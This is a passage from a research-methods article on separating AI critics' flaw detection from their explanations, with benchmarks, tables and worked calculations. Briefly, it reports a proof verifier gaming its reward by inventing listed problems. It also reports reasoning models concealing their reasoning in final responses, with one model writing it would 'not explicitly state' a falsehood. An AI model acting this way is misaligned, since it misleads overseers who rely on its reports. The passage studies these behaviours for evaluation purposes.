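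The raw gap also equals the difference between two cells of the table, (200 − 50)/1,000, or 15 percentage points. It understates the failures to explain, which affect 20% of the answers, because it subtracts the 50 valid critiques of undetected flaws.

The two scores alone don't determine how many of the detected flaws the model explained. If the model detected 80% of the flaws and wrote valid critiques for 65%, it did both for between 45% and 65% of them. It could therefore have explained between 56% and 81% of the flaws it detected, with the same raw gap of 15 points.

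The model has to be made to write critiques even for answers it didn't judge flawed. Otherwise, the cell with 50 answers would always be empty. The model may write a valid critique of an undetected flaw because its threshold for saying "flawed" is too high, because it found the flaw while writing the critique, or because it made a guess that the checker confirmed. The logit margin helps identify the first cause, because those answers should have margins just short of the threshold.

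### Lucky detections

Some of the 800 detections may be luck. A model that sometimes calls sound answers flawed will probably also call some flawed answers flawed without noticing what is wrong with them. These count as detections, but the model can't be expected to explain the flaws.

We can estimate how many detections are lucky guesses from the false-alarm rate. Suppose the model flags every answer whose flaw it notices, and flags other flawed answers as often as it flags sound ones. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, it passes 90% of the answers whose flaws it doesn't notice. It passed 200 flawed answers, so it didn't notice the flaws in about 222 (200/0.9). About 22 of the 800 detections are therefore lucky guesses.

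In general, with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the share of all flawed answers that the model flags by luck is

F(1 − H)/(1 − F).

A detector with a 60% hit rate and a 40% false alarm rate would flag 26.7% of flaws by luck. Out of 1,000 flaws, it would flag 600, about 267 of them by luck and only about 333 because it detected the flaw.

The correction can greatly change the share of detected flaws that a model seems to explain. Suppose this second model writes valid critiques for 300 of its 600 hits and 100 of its 400 misses, so it seems to explain half of the flaws it detects. If it explains lucky hits as often as misses, 25% of the time, about 67 of the 300 valid critiques come from lucky hits. That leaves 233 valid critiques for the 333 flaws it noticed, or 70%. The same correction raises the first model's figure only from 75% to 76%.

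This calculation treats noticing as all or nothing, although a model's confidence that a flaw is present usually comes in degrees. It also can't remove detections that rely on a cue such as length or writing style. If the cue predicts flaws, it produces more hits than false alarms, and the formula counts most of the extra hits as noticed flaws. The corrected figure is best reported next to the raw one.

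### Comparing both routes at equal false-alarm rates

Critiques have a false-alarm rate too, because when a model is required to criticize a sound answer, raters sometimes accept the critique. A detector that flags 10% of sound answers should not be compared with critiques that persuade raters of a flaw in 20% of sound answers.

Raters judge forced critiques of flawed and sound answers mixed together, without knowing which answers are flawed or what verdict the model gave. A critique of a flawed answer counts as a hit if the rater accepts it and it matches the known flaw. Any accepted critique of a sound answer is a false alarm. The researcher then adjusts the detector's threshold until the detector and the critiques have the same false-alarm rate, and compares their hit rates.

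The table shows how much this could matter for the model with 80% hits and 10% false alarms. It assumes the detector's scores for flawed and sound answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Sound answers whose critique raters accept | Detector's hits at that false-alarm rate | Valid critiques of flawed answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| 10% | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
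| 20% | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

The critiques of flawed answers are equally good in every row, but the gap ranges from 0 to 25 points. If raters also rate their confidence in each critique, the researcher can vary the cutoff for accepting a critique and compare the two routes at several false-alarm rates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separated the two kinds of error in a similar way. A strong model answered programming or logic problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In one condition, the judge saw only the answering model's arguments. In the other, it also saw arguments from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

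In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge's rate of rejecting right answers stayed roughly flat. But these critics did not have to object to right answers, so the result doesn't show how often a judge would accept a critique of a right answer if the critic were forced to write one.

In the other two pairings, the critic had no clear effect. It was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked answers much less often when a critic was involved, treating the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis. It still points to a risk for studies of the gap, because if a judge simply takes the critic's word, the critique route measures the critic's detection a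 second time instead of its explanations.

### Why a right verdict is not a good critique

Some benchmarks make that mistake by design because they score a critique by its final verdict. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models analyse an answer and then judge whether it was correct. They compared only the judgement with the true label, and described this as an implicit assessment of the analysis.

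In one of their examples, a customer buys two four-packs of razors at $4 a pack, with one pack free and a $2 coupon. The answer includes the price of both packs and gets 75 cents per razor. The model's critique points out that the second pack is free, calculates a price of 25 cents and labels the answer incorrect. A critique that gave the coupon as the error instead would have received the same score, as long as it ended with "incorrect". The critique score therefore measures only detection, so a study that used it could not find a gap, however bad the explanations were.

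Tang and colleagues measured how often right verdicts come with bad analyses. They used a 2024 benchmark called CriticBench, which is different from Luo and colleagues' earlier benchmark of the same name. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, and graduate students in science and engineering judged the critiques.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
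| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all cases combined a right verdict with a low-quality critique. Scoring by verdict would have counted those critiques as good. Critiques were high-quality in 68% of the cases with a right verdict (55.3/81.3) and 78% of the cases with a wrong one (14.6/18.7).

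The critiques were high-quality about ten percentage points more often when the verdict was wrong, but there were so few wrong verdicts that this difference could easily be chance. Tang and colleagues describe using 100 problems, but their percentages don't fit a sample of 100. The smallest sample that fits is 123 critiques, with 68 of 100 high-quality among right verdicts and 18 of 23 among wrong ones.

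The two rates also measure different things, because the graduate students applied a different test in each case:

| Solution | Verdict | The critique is low-quality if its analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Wrong" | misses the true error |
| Correct | "Correct" | claims that a step contains an error |
| Wrong | "Correct" | points out an error in a step |
| Correct | "Wrong" | confirms that every step is correct |

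The 78% measures consistency, because after a wrong verdict, a critique counts as high-quality if its analysis doesn't contradict the verdict. A critique that marks every step of a wrong solution as correct would be high-quality, though it explains nothing. If a critique identified an error and then called the solution correct, it would be low-quality, even though it may have explained a flaw that the verdict doesn't reflect.

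The 68% includes correct solutions, which have no flaw to explain, so even this figure is not the share of detected flaws that the model explained. The audit would need to report the first row of this table separately to give that share.

### Scoring the verdict and the reason separately

More recent work has scored the verdict and the explanation on the same answers. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 888 proofs written by other models and asked whether each was valid and why. Experts had already marked the errors, including the first fatal one. One score counts only the verdict. For the other, a grading model also compares the reasons with the experts' notes and can give partial credit. The grading model agreed with experts 96.7% of the time.

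| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Score with reasons, invalid proofs | Second score divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 79% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 80% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 92% |

Subtracting the explanation score from the detection score gives a gap of 18.2 points for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 2.9 for Claude-Opus-4.8. But Claude rejected only about half as many of the invalid proofs as GPT did, so it had fewer opportunities to give a wrong reason. Dividing the explanation score by the detection score accounts for this, and Claude still has the higher ratio. The ratio only approximates the share of detected flaws that a model explained, because the explanation score includes partial credit.

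GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected almost six times as many valid proofs as Claude, so more of its correct rejections were probably luck. The formula for lucky detections attributes about 7 of its 73.3 points to luck, compared with about 2 of Claude's 37.9. If none of these lucky rejections earned credit for their reasons, excluding them would raise the ratios to 83% and 98%.

Part of the remaining difference may come from which flaws each model caught. A cautious model probably rejects mainly the proofs with obvious errors, which are also easier to explain. A model that also catches subtler errors has to explain those too, so its ratio can be lower even if it explains the obvious errors just as well. A fairer comparison would use only the proofs that both models rejected. That set would contain relatively few subtle errors, so the study should also report how well each model explained the flaws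 that only it detected.

Another approach is to hold detection accuracy constant and see whether the explanations can change. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to check proofs by listing the problems it found and giving a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it only for matching the experts' score and following the format. They realised that the model could give a flawed proof the right score, invent the problems it listed, and still earn the full reward.

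To prevent this, they trained a second model to rate whether the listed problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first model's reward by that rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. Explanations can therefore improve a good deal with no change in detection. The size of the improvement is less certain because the second model both measured it and helped determine the reward, so the first model may have learned to write what the second model rated highly.

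*Judging the Justification* (2026) applies the same idea to judgements about which of two responses is better. When several sampled judgements reach the same correct verdict, the training method favours those with better reasons. Wang and colleagues rewarded models only when both the choice and the reasons were right, which raised agreement with human reasons from 25% to 37%. Agreement fell when they rewarded only the choice, so training a model to detect better can make its explanations worse.

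### What happens when the reward is only a better answer

Training can also go wrong in the other direction, by improving feedback while leaving detection poor. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. One model, the actor, answered a question. The critic judged and critiqued the answer, and the actor rewrote it. Only the critic learned.

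In early experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, the team tried three rewards based on the rewrite:

- 1 if the rewritten answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
- The change in correctness, which is 1 for a wrong answer made right and −1 for a right answer made wrong.
- 1 for a wrong answer made right, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right and 0 for any wrong rewrite.

The first two rewards made the critics too cautious. They spoiled fewer right answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The similar effects make sense, because these two rewards differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critique can't change. The reward with the 0.2 made the critics too aggressive. They fixed more wrong answers but did not spoil fewer right ones. With each of the three rewards, the critics got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging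 the other.

A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose the actor keeps any answer that the critic approves. When the critic objects, the actor fixes a share r of wrong answers and spoils a share b of right ones. If the critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability q, the first reward makes it worth objecting when

q × r > (1 − q) × b.

If r and b are equal, the critic should object when q is above 50%. If the actor spoils right answers three times as easily as it fixes wrong ones, the critic should object only when q is above 75%. The reward with the 0.2 multiplies the right-hand side by 0.2, so with equal r and b the critic should object when q is above 17%. These rewards strongly affect how readily the critic objects, but they only indirectly reward it for telling right answers from wrong ones.

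Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns

r_refine + β₁ × r_dis,

where r_refine is 1 if the rewrite is right, r_dis is the verdict reward from the first stage and β₁ sets how much the verdict counts. A penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic helps to preserve its detection.

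The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH. CTRL, the method of Xie and colleagues, rewards only the rewrite. The last column gives accuracy after rewriting when an oracle supplies the verdict.

| Critic | Verdicts that were right | Accuracy after rewriting | With an oracle verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% | – |
| Trained on example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% | 48.4% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
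| First stage only | 78.7% | 45.9% | – |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% | 53.3% |

Compared with CTRL, the two-stage method raised detection from 69.3% to 82.8% and accuracy after rewriting from 46.1% to 48.6%. CTRL's detection was weaker than it looks, because the actor's first answers were wrong 63.1% of the time and a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored only about six points lower.

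Results from the first stage alone show that detection can improve without much benefit to the rewrites. The first-stage critic was 12.2 points better at detection than the critic trained on examples, but accuracy after rewriting was only 1.7 points higher. It was also 9.4 points better than CTRL at detection, yet the rewrites were no better. In one published example, the first-stage critic recognised that an answer was wrong but made a poor suggestion, and the actor's new answer was wrong too. After the second stage, the critic made a useful suggestion for the same answer, and the actor corrected it.

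Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered detection to 77.7%, slightly below the first-stage result, and lowered accuracy after rewriting to 47.3%. A critic trained only to help the actor can therefore lose some of its ability to detect flaws.

### What an oracle verdict isolates

In the last column of the table, an oracle rather than the critic decides whether the answer is right, so a critic gains nothing from better verdicts and the result depends more on how useful its feedback is. Xi and colleagues used this condition to measure helpfulness separately from detection.

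If the actor keeps every answer that the oracle calls right, the share of wrong answers it corrects is the gain in accuracy divided by the original error rate. With CTRL, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 50.2%, a gain of 13.3 points against an original error rate of 63.1%, so the actor corrected 21% of the wrong answers. With the two-stage critic, it corrected 26%.

When both critics were given perfect verdicts, the two-stage critic's lead over CTRL grew from 2.5 points to 3.1. It also grew for the other five combinations of model and dataset. For the 7B model on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it went from 0.7 points to 4.7. If the lead had come only from better verdicts, it would have disappeared, so the two-stage critic's feedback must itself have been more useful.

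An oracle verdict doesn't fully separate feedback from detection. The oracle can establish that an answer is wrong, but the critic still has to find the error. If the oracle only decides which answers the actor rewrites, a critic that missed the error may even give the actor a critique that marks every step correct. A critic that finds more errors will therefore still do better, even if it explains them no better.

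Telling the critic that the answer is wrong before it writes the critique keeps it from approving the answer. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a model can explain a flaw once it knows there is one. It doesn't show whether the model could have explained the flaws it detected on its own, because being told may lead it to search harder. The test also needs the generic message "This answer is wrong" as a control.

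On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in mathematics and other subjects, the actor improved even without an accurate critic. The actor was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 21.6% of its first answers were right. The critic trained on examples gave the right verdict only 24.4% of the time, about what it would get by approving nearly every answer, yet accuracy rose to 29.8% after the actor rewrote its answers. With the two-stage critic, which gave the right verdict 51.1% of the time, accuracy rose to 30.4%. Most of the improvement probably came from the actor's second attempt.

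Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o use reference solutions to assess 600 critiques that had led the actor to correct a wrong answer. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of the critiques as high-quality and judged that 96.2% gave the right verdict. In the other 23 or so, the critic misjudged the answer but the actor corrected it anyway. The sample contains only successful corrections, so it doesn't show how often the critic explained the flaws it detected.

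### Why the two abilities cannot be fully separated

Xi and colleagues conclude from the oracle results that training the critic to detect flaws also made its feedback more helpful, and that the two abilities are "not entirely independent". This is plausible because a model has to find an error before it can explain it reliably. But the comparison with CTRL doesn't isolate the effect of detection training, since the methods also used different learning algorithms. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy after rewriting from 48.6% to 47.6%, but that test didn't use the oracle, so worse verdicts could explain the drop. A more direct test would compare the critic with and without the first stage under an oracle verdict.

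If the abilities depend on each other, a researcher can't improve one and assume the other stays the same. Better detection also changes which flaws belong in the comparison. Suppose that after more training, the model in the first example detects 100 additional flaws and explains 40 of them. It now explains 640 of 900 detected flaws, or 71%, down from 75%. The model explains the original 800 as well as before, but the rate fell because the new flaws are harder to explain. A study that follows a model through training should therefore also report results for the flaws the model detected at every stage.

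The difficulty of the flaws can also make detection and explanation look more closely connected than they are. In the first example, the model wrote valid critiques for 75% of the flaws it detected and 25% of those it didn't, so detecting a flaw seems to help a great deal in explaining it. But the same totals could come from 700 easy flaws and 300 hard ones:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
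|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, valid critique | 585 | 15 | 600 |
| Detected, no valid critique | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not detected, valid critique | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Not detected, no valid critique | 4 | 146 | 150 |

The model wrote valid critiques for 88% of the easy flaws it detected and 89% of those it didn't. For the hard flaws, the figures are 11% and 12%. Within each group, detection makes almost no difference to how often the critique is valid. Detection and valid critiques are correlated in the totals because the model both detects and explains easy flaws more often.

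The overall figure of 75% also combines very different results for easy and hard flaws. The model explained 88% of the easy flaws it detected but only 11% of the hard ones, which are the flaws a supervisor most needs help with. A study should therefore make a separate table for each level of difficulty. A good measure of a flaw's difficulty is how often other models detect and explain it, because this doesn't depend on the results of the model under test.

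## Giving detection and critique equal effort and equivalent prompts

Even when researchers test detection and explanation on the same flaws, the comparison is unfair if they work harder to elicit one ability than the other. A model trained on 30,000 verdicts and given a carefully tuned yes/no prompt may seem bad at explaining flaws only because its critiques didn't get the same training and prompt tuning. The wording of the two prompts can also create or hide a gap.

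### What can be unequal

| Kind of effort | How it can be unequal | How to even it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The detector learns from more or better labels | Train both on the same answers, and test several amounts of data |
| Prompt design | The team tries ten detection prompts and one critique prompt | Try the same number for each, on separate questions |
| Samples | The critic gets eight attempts and the detector gets one | Average eight verdicts |
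| Written reasoning | The critic writes a paragraph and the detector writes one word | Give both the same token limit |
| Outside checks | A person filters the critiques but not the verdicts | Also score critiques that the model has chosen itself |

The 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues used about twice as many detection examples as critiques in training. The summarisation set had 31,279 detection examples and 15,277 critiques, and the synthetic tasks had 100,000 and 50,000. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a sound answer can help train a detector but gives a critic nothing to explain. In the synthetic data, exactly half of the detection examples were wrong answers, and the critiques covered that half, so the detector and the critic were trained on the same number of flawed answers.

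Joint training used the same underlying model for both tasks but did not give it equal practice at them. The number of examples is also a crude measure of practice, because a verdict is one token while a critique might be 20. If critiques were that long, the model learned from about 300,000 tokens of critiques and 31,000 tokens of verdicts, so it is hard to say which ability got more training.

The quality of the training critiques matters too. According to *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), more than 47% of the critiques in the 2022 summarisation test set are not constructive. For example, one critique calls a sentence unnecessary without saying which sentence it means. If the training critiques are similar, only about 8,000 of the 15,277 are constructive. This standard is strict, since it rejects critiques that can't be acted on without the source text,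 which the 2022 labellers had. But a model trained on vague critiques may write vague ones even when it has found a specific flaw.

A simple check is to train the critic on a quarter, half and all of the available critiques. If its score is still rising with the full set, more critiques would probably raise it further, and part of the gap comes from a shortage of data. The detector needs the same test, because its score may still be rising too.

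### The gap as a curve over effort

No single budget is the right one for comparing the two abilities. They can't even be equal at the smallest budget, because a verdict takes one token and a critique takes a few dozen. A study should therefore measure both at several budgets and report the gap at each. The detector can spend its tokens on reasoning or on repeated verdicts, and the critic can spend them on reasoning or on extra critiques from which the model picks one. Suppose a study finds these hit rates at equal false-alarm rates:

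| Tokens per answer | Flaws detected | Flaws explained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 50% | 26 points |
| 1,000 | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
| 10,000 | 84% | 79% | 5 points |

A study that allowed 10,000 tokens for detection and 100 for critiques would report a gap of 34 points for this model, but the same study with the budgets reversed would report a gap of −3 points.

A small 2022 test by Saunders and colleagues shows how using too few model-written critiques can understate how much they help. Labellers produced 0.74 critiques per summary on their own, 1.06 when shown four model-written critiques and 1.31 when shown eight. The second four raised the count nearly as much as the first four, and labellers took about six minutes in every condition. The test counted critiques rather than known flaws, so some of the increase may be nitpicking.

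*RPCBench*, the set of recommendation requests with faulty premises, provides the closest thing to a curve for recent reasoning models. Chen and colleagues sorted each model's responses into ten equal groups by reasoning length. The table shows five of these groups, averaged over seven models. The diagnosis score is the rate at which the responses detect faults, multiplied by the share of marks earned for diagnosing the detected faults, so a missed fault scores zero.

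| Group | Median length of reasoning | Fault noted in reasoning | Fault noted in response | Diagnosis score | Gap in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 930 tokens | 69.5% | 56.0% | 53.1 | 2.9 points |
| Third | 1,691 tokens | 79.5% | 61.1% | 56.9 | 4.2 points |
| Seventh | 2,828 tokens | 84.1% | 62.9% | 55.3 | 7.6 points |
| Ninth | 3,847 tokens | 80.1% | 56.1% | 48.2 | 7.9 points |
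| Longest | 4,855 tokens | 70.2% | 38.9% | 31.1 | 7.8 points |

The gap grew with the length of the reasoning up to the seventh group and then stayed flat while both scores fell. However, the team didn't assign reasoning lengths, and the models probably reasoned longest about the hardest requests. The team also capped outputs at 6,000 tokens, which may have cut off some responses in the last group.

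Chen and colleagues adjusted for the model, the type of fault, the dataset and the length of the request and its context. After adjustment, detection in the response rose from 55% for fairly short reasoning to 60% for very long reasoning, while the share of responses that fully diagnosed the fault and handled it in a fully suitable way fell from 50% to 23%. The adjustment can't remove every difference in difficulty, so these figures don't show that longer reasoning causes worse explanations. Testing that would require an experiment that assigns the reasoning budget to each request at random.

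A gap that shrinks with effort suggests that the model can explain many of the flaws but needs extra reasoning to do so. A developer could then narrow the gap with more tokens or better training data. But the gap may have shrunk only because detection reached its ceiling while critiques were still improving. Extra reasoning may also find flaws that the quick verdict missed, so a better critique doesn't prove that the model is explaining what it first detected.

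A persistent gap shows that critiques did not catch up within the budgets and methods tested. In 2022, sampling more critiques stopped helping before critiques matched the detector. This doesn't show that the models couldn't explain the remaining flaws. They had not been trained with reinforcement learning, which has since improved critics, and a better prompt might also have worked. If the detector relies on a cue such as writing style, the gap may persist at any budget because there may be no actual flaw for a critique to explain.

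### When the reasoning already contains the critique

A reasoning model checking a sum may write "the sixth digit should be 4" before it answers "yes, there is a flaw". Its verdict then depends on a critique it has already written, so the verdict no longer measures detection separately from explanation. Comparing that verdict with a later critique mostly tests whether the model can repeat its explanation.

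| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before the verdict | Keeps detection separate from articulation | Understates what the model can detect |
| Equal reasoning budgets | Treats both abilities alike | The reasoning may contain the critique |
| Hidden reasoning scored separately | Distinguishes not finding a flaw from not reporting it | Requires access to the reasoning, which may be incomplete |

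Forbidding reasoning hurts performance. On the logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B was right 90% of the time after reasoning and no more than 82% of the time without it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that its judges were less consistent on both easy and hard questions when they had to give a verdict without first explaining it.

The logit margin at the first token can also be misleading if the model would have started its reply with something other than a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, showed models pairs of responses in both orders and asked them to choose the better one, replying with one character. On JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical comparisons, three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict in at least one order for 12% to 49% of pairs.

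The team compared two ways of getting a verdict for 924 such pairs. Swapping the responses changed the verdict in 90% of pairs when they took whichever label had the higher score at the first token, and in 48% when they let the model finish writing. In 827 of the 829 pairs where the first-token verdict changed, it had favoured whichever response came first. The first-token scores therefore mostly reflected position and were a poor measure of quality.

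This seems to conflict with the logic problems, where the first-token margin worked well even for the model that often failed to write YES or NO. The results probably differ because the larger models could judge the logic problems without writing anything down, while JudgeBench questions call for step-by-step work. On short instruction-following comparisons, Qwen3-8B always started with a verdict. A study that uses the margin should therefore report how often the model's most likely first token is a verdict. This takes one pass through the model per answer and no labels.

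When the first token isn't a verdict, the researcher can let the model write a full reply. Villuri and colleagues needed full replies for only 14% of their 11,596 prompts. The first token isn't always the final verdict, because models sometimes started with one verdict and reasoned their way to the other. Across four models, this happened in 0% to 5.5% of the replies the team checked.

If the model gets 1,000 tokens of reasoning for detection and 1,000 for critique, the comparison is fair in effort. It measures whether the model can work out that an answer is flawed and whether it can then tell a user why. This is useful for oversight, but the researcher has to read the reasoning to know when the model identified a flaw and failed to explain it.

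*RPCBench* scores hidden reasoning separately from the final response and shows how much detection rates can differ between the two. Seven models produced 31,172 responses, and they noted the fault in their reasoning in 79% of cases and in their final response in 58%. In 6,625 cases, or 27% of those where the fault appeared in the reasoning, it was missing from the final response. That share was 12% when a request depended on information outside the data provided, but 73% when it left out something the model needed to know.

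One such request asked which of two weight benches could support the user and the plates, without giving a weight. A model might notice the omission, decide that one bench is probably strong enough and recommend it. The model has put the problem into words, so leaving it out of the response is a failure to report the flaw. Since the requests didn't ask about faults, a forced critique might have led models to report many of these problems.

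Models can also deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of the response. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. In some cases, the reasoning reached the correct answer but then switched to the hinted one, and the response gave a justification that had never appeared in the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B even wrote in its reasoning that it would "not explicitly state" that an option was false. A model's final critique therefore does not always summarize its reasoning.

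The reasoning is also an incomplete record. In the silent recoveries in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the text never mentions an error. When the model starts with a verdict, a study should use the margin without reasoning as its main measure of detection. It should also compare detection and critique at equal budgets, with the reasoning scored separately. If only the second comparison is possible, its result is better described as a gap between finding flaws and reporting them.

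### Whether the verdict or the critique comes first

When one reply contains both a verdict and a critique, whichever comes first can influence the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria. These models wrote the critique first, the verdict first, or only a verdict. Three stronger models supplied the correct labels by majority vote.

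Putting the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, the critique supported the verdict more often than when the critique came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a wrong critique and then follow it. But better agreement doesn't prove that the critiques are better, because a model that has already given a wrong verdict can write a critique that supports it.

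The judges also approved answers more readily when they gave the verdict first. They recognised more of the criteria that an answer met and fewer of those it failed. In a study of flaws, this would mean fewer false alarms but also fewer flaws detected.

Other instructions have the same effect. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a response misuses what it knows about a user. Asking the judges to start with the evidence made them catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. A prompt built around a table of the user's situation made them catch fewer errors and generally raise fewer false alarms. *PersEvalBench* concludes that these prompts changed the judges' tendencies, not the quality of their judgements. When a gap changes with the order of the reply, researchers should therefore measure it again at equal false-alarm rates before crediting the change to better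 detection.

The safest design is to request the verdict and the critique in separate calls, so that neither can influence the other. The format Saunders and colleagues used in 2022 takes less compute because the model reads the answer only once. The researcher records the margin between "yes" and "no", and then the model writes the critique. Saunders and colleagues briefly tried other orders on the reading-comprehension task and found little difference, but they thought the best order might depend on the task.

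### Prompts that presuppose a flaw

The 2022 prompt was "Are there any critiques for the above answer? If so, write one". For a forced critique, the reply always began with "Yes", and the model continued from there. The critic therefore started from the premise that the answer had a flaw, while the detector had to decide whether it did. This premise is a correct hint when the answer is flawed, but it pushes the model to invent a problem when the answer is sound. In a study that collects critiques only for flawed answers, the critic gets the hint but is never pushed to invent a problem in a sound answer.

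*RPCBench* has the opposite imbalance because its prompt never asks the model to look for faults. In 400 matched pairs of sound and faulty requests, the models noted the fault in 49% of the faulty requests and raised a false alarm on 0.55% of the sound ones. With so few false alarms, they probably left some faults unmentioned that they would have reported if asked. Comparing this detection rate with a forced critique would mix up how well models notice faults with how willing they are to mention them.

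One solution is to add a critique prompt that lets the model reply that there is no flaw. This reply counts as a miss if the answer is flawed and as correct if it is sound. The difference between the score on this prompt and the score on the prompt that presupposes a flaw shows how much the presupposition affects the score.

Another solution is to use the same premise for both tasks. The researcher shows the model two answers, tells it that exactly one is flawed, and asks in separate calls which one is flawed and what the flaw is. But seeing both answers makes detection much easier. In *PersEvalBench*, judges scoring responses one at a time ranked the right response above the flawed one in 63% of pairs and gave equal scores in another 36%. Judges shown both responses together chose correctly 89% of the time. The critique prompt must therefore also include both answers, and the result applies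 only to side-by-side comparisons.

A yes/no question can also contain a presupposition, and reversing the question shows whether the model is responding to the answer or only tends to agree. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question in the logic task, which reversed every correct reply, Qwen3-0.6B still mostly replied YES, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 38%. Of its 40 NO replies, 32 were wrong because they were to invalid conclusions, for which the correct reply was now YES. The model therefore still had some information about validity, but applied it in the wrong direction.

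*FramingQA* (2026) asks about each case in many ways, including versions that assume a wrong answer and versions with a negation. Its strictest score counts a case only if every reply is correct. This rule removes credit for habitual agreement but makes scores hard to compare with ordinary accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of four versions would score about 66% if its errors were independent. A gap study that uses this rule for verdicts would need to apply it to critiques as well.

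### Label words, option order and the threshold

Villuri and colleagues ran the most thorough test of prompt wording for detection. They combined five models, three phrasings of the logic question, four sets of labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations. The labels were words with a relevant meaning in 90 configurations, and in the other 30 they were arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one.

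With meaningful labels, accuracy depended almost entirely on the threshold. Across the 90 configurations, the farther the average margin was from zero, in standard deviations, the lower accuracy tended to be (Spearman correlation of −0.93). Once the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the model's accuracy was at chance, however well its margins ranked the conclusions.

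The ranking was much steadier than accuracy. For each model, the AUC of the margin varied one-half to one-eighth as much. For Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy ranged from 87% to 92% over 18 configurations, while AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. Fitting one threshold for each configuration removed most of the variation in accuracy. For the 4B model, the standard deviation fell from 10.7 points to 2.2.

A prompt can change the measured gap by many points without changing what the model detects. When a threshold set on one phrasing was applied to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar average margins, but only 63% to 75% if the averages were two standard deviations apart. Estimating the threshold from prompts with placeholder text instead of a real problem raised accuracy only to 56%.

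The arbitrary symbols caused a different failure. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means the margin was higher for almost every invalid conclusion than for the valid ones. The model could tell them apart but attached the wrong symbol to each. Changing the threshold can't fix this, and a researcher who saw only an accuracy near 50% might conclude that the model had detected nothing. An AUC far below 0.5 is a sign of this problem, and labels such as "yes" and "no" avoid it.

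Even the choice between ordinary labels can affect whether the model starts with a verdict. In the *First Token* experiments, Qwen3-8B did so in both orders for 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and for 68% when they were 1 and 2.

These results also show how uneven prompt tuning can widen the measured gap. If the accuracies of different prompts follow a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The 4B model's standard deviation was 2.2 points after threshold fitting, so a team that tried ten detection prompts and kept the best would gain about 3.4 points. If the same team tried only one critique prompt, the gap would grow by that amount. Without fitted thresholds, the effect could be much larger. The factorial measured only detection, so nobody knows whether critiques vary as much with the prompt.

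### Worked examples can help or hurt

Adding worked examples to a prompt can raise or lower a detector's score. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with and without examples on finding wrong steps in reasoning about audio. Their score combines catching wrong steps and accepting correct ones.

| Model | Without examples | With examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 43.5 | 34.5 | −9.0 |
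| Phi-4-Multimodal | 47.3 | 43.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 41.1 | 42.1 | +1.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 64.3 | 67.9 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 44.5 | 49.7 | +5.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 38.1 | 50.5 | +12.4 |

Gemma-4-E4B had the lowest score of the eleven models without examples in the prompt and the fourth highest with them. The top three models kept the same order in both tests, so the prompt mainly affected the ranking of the other eight.

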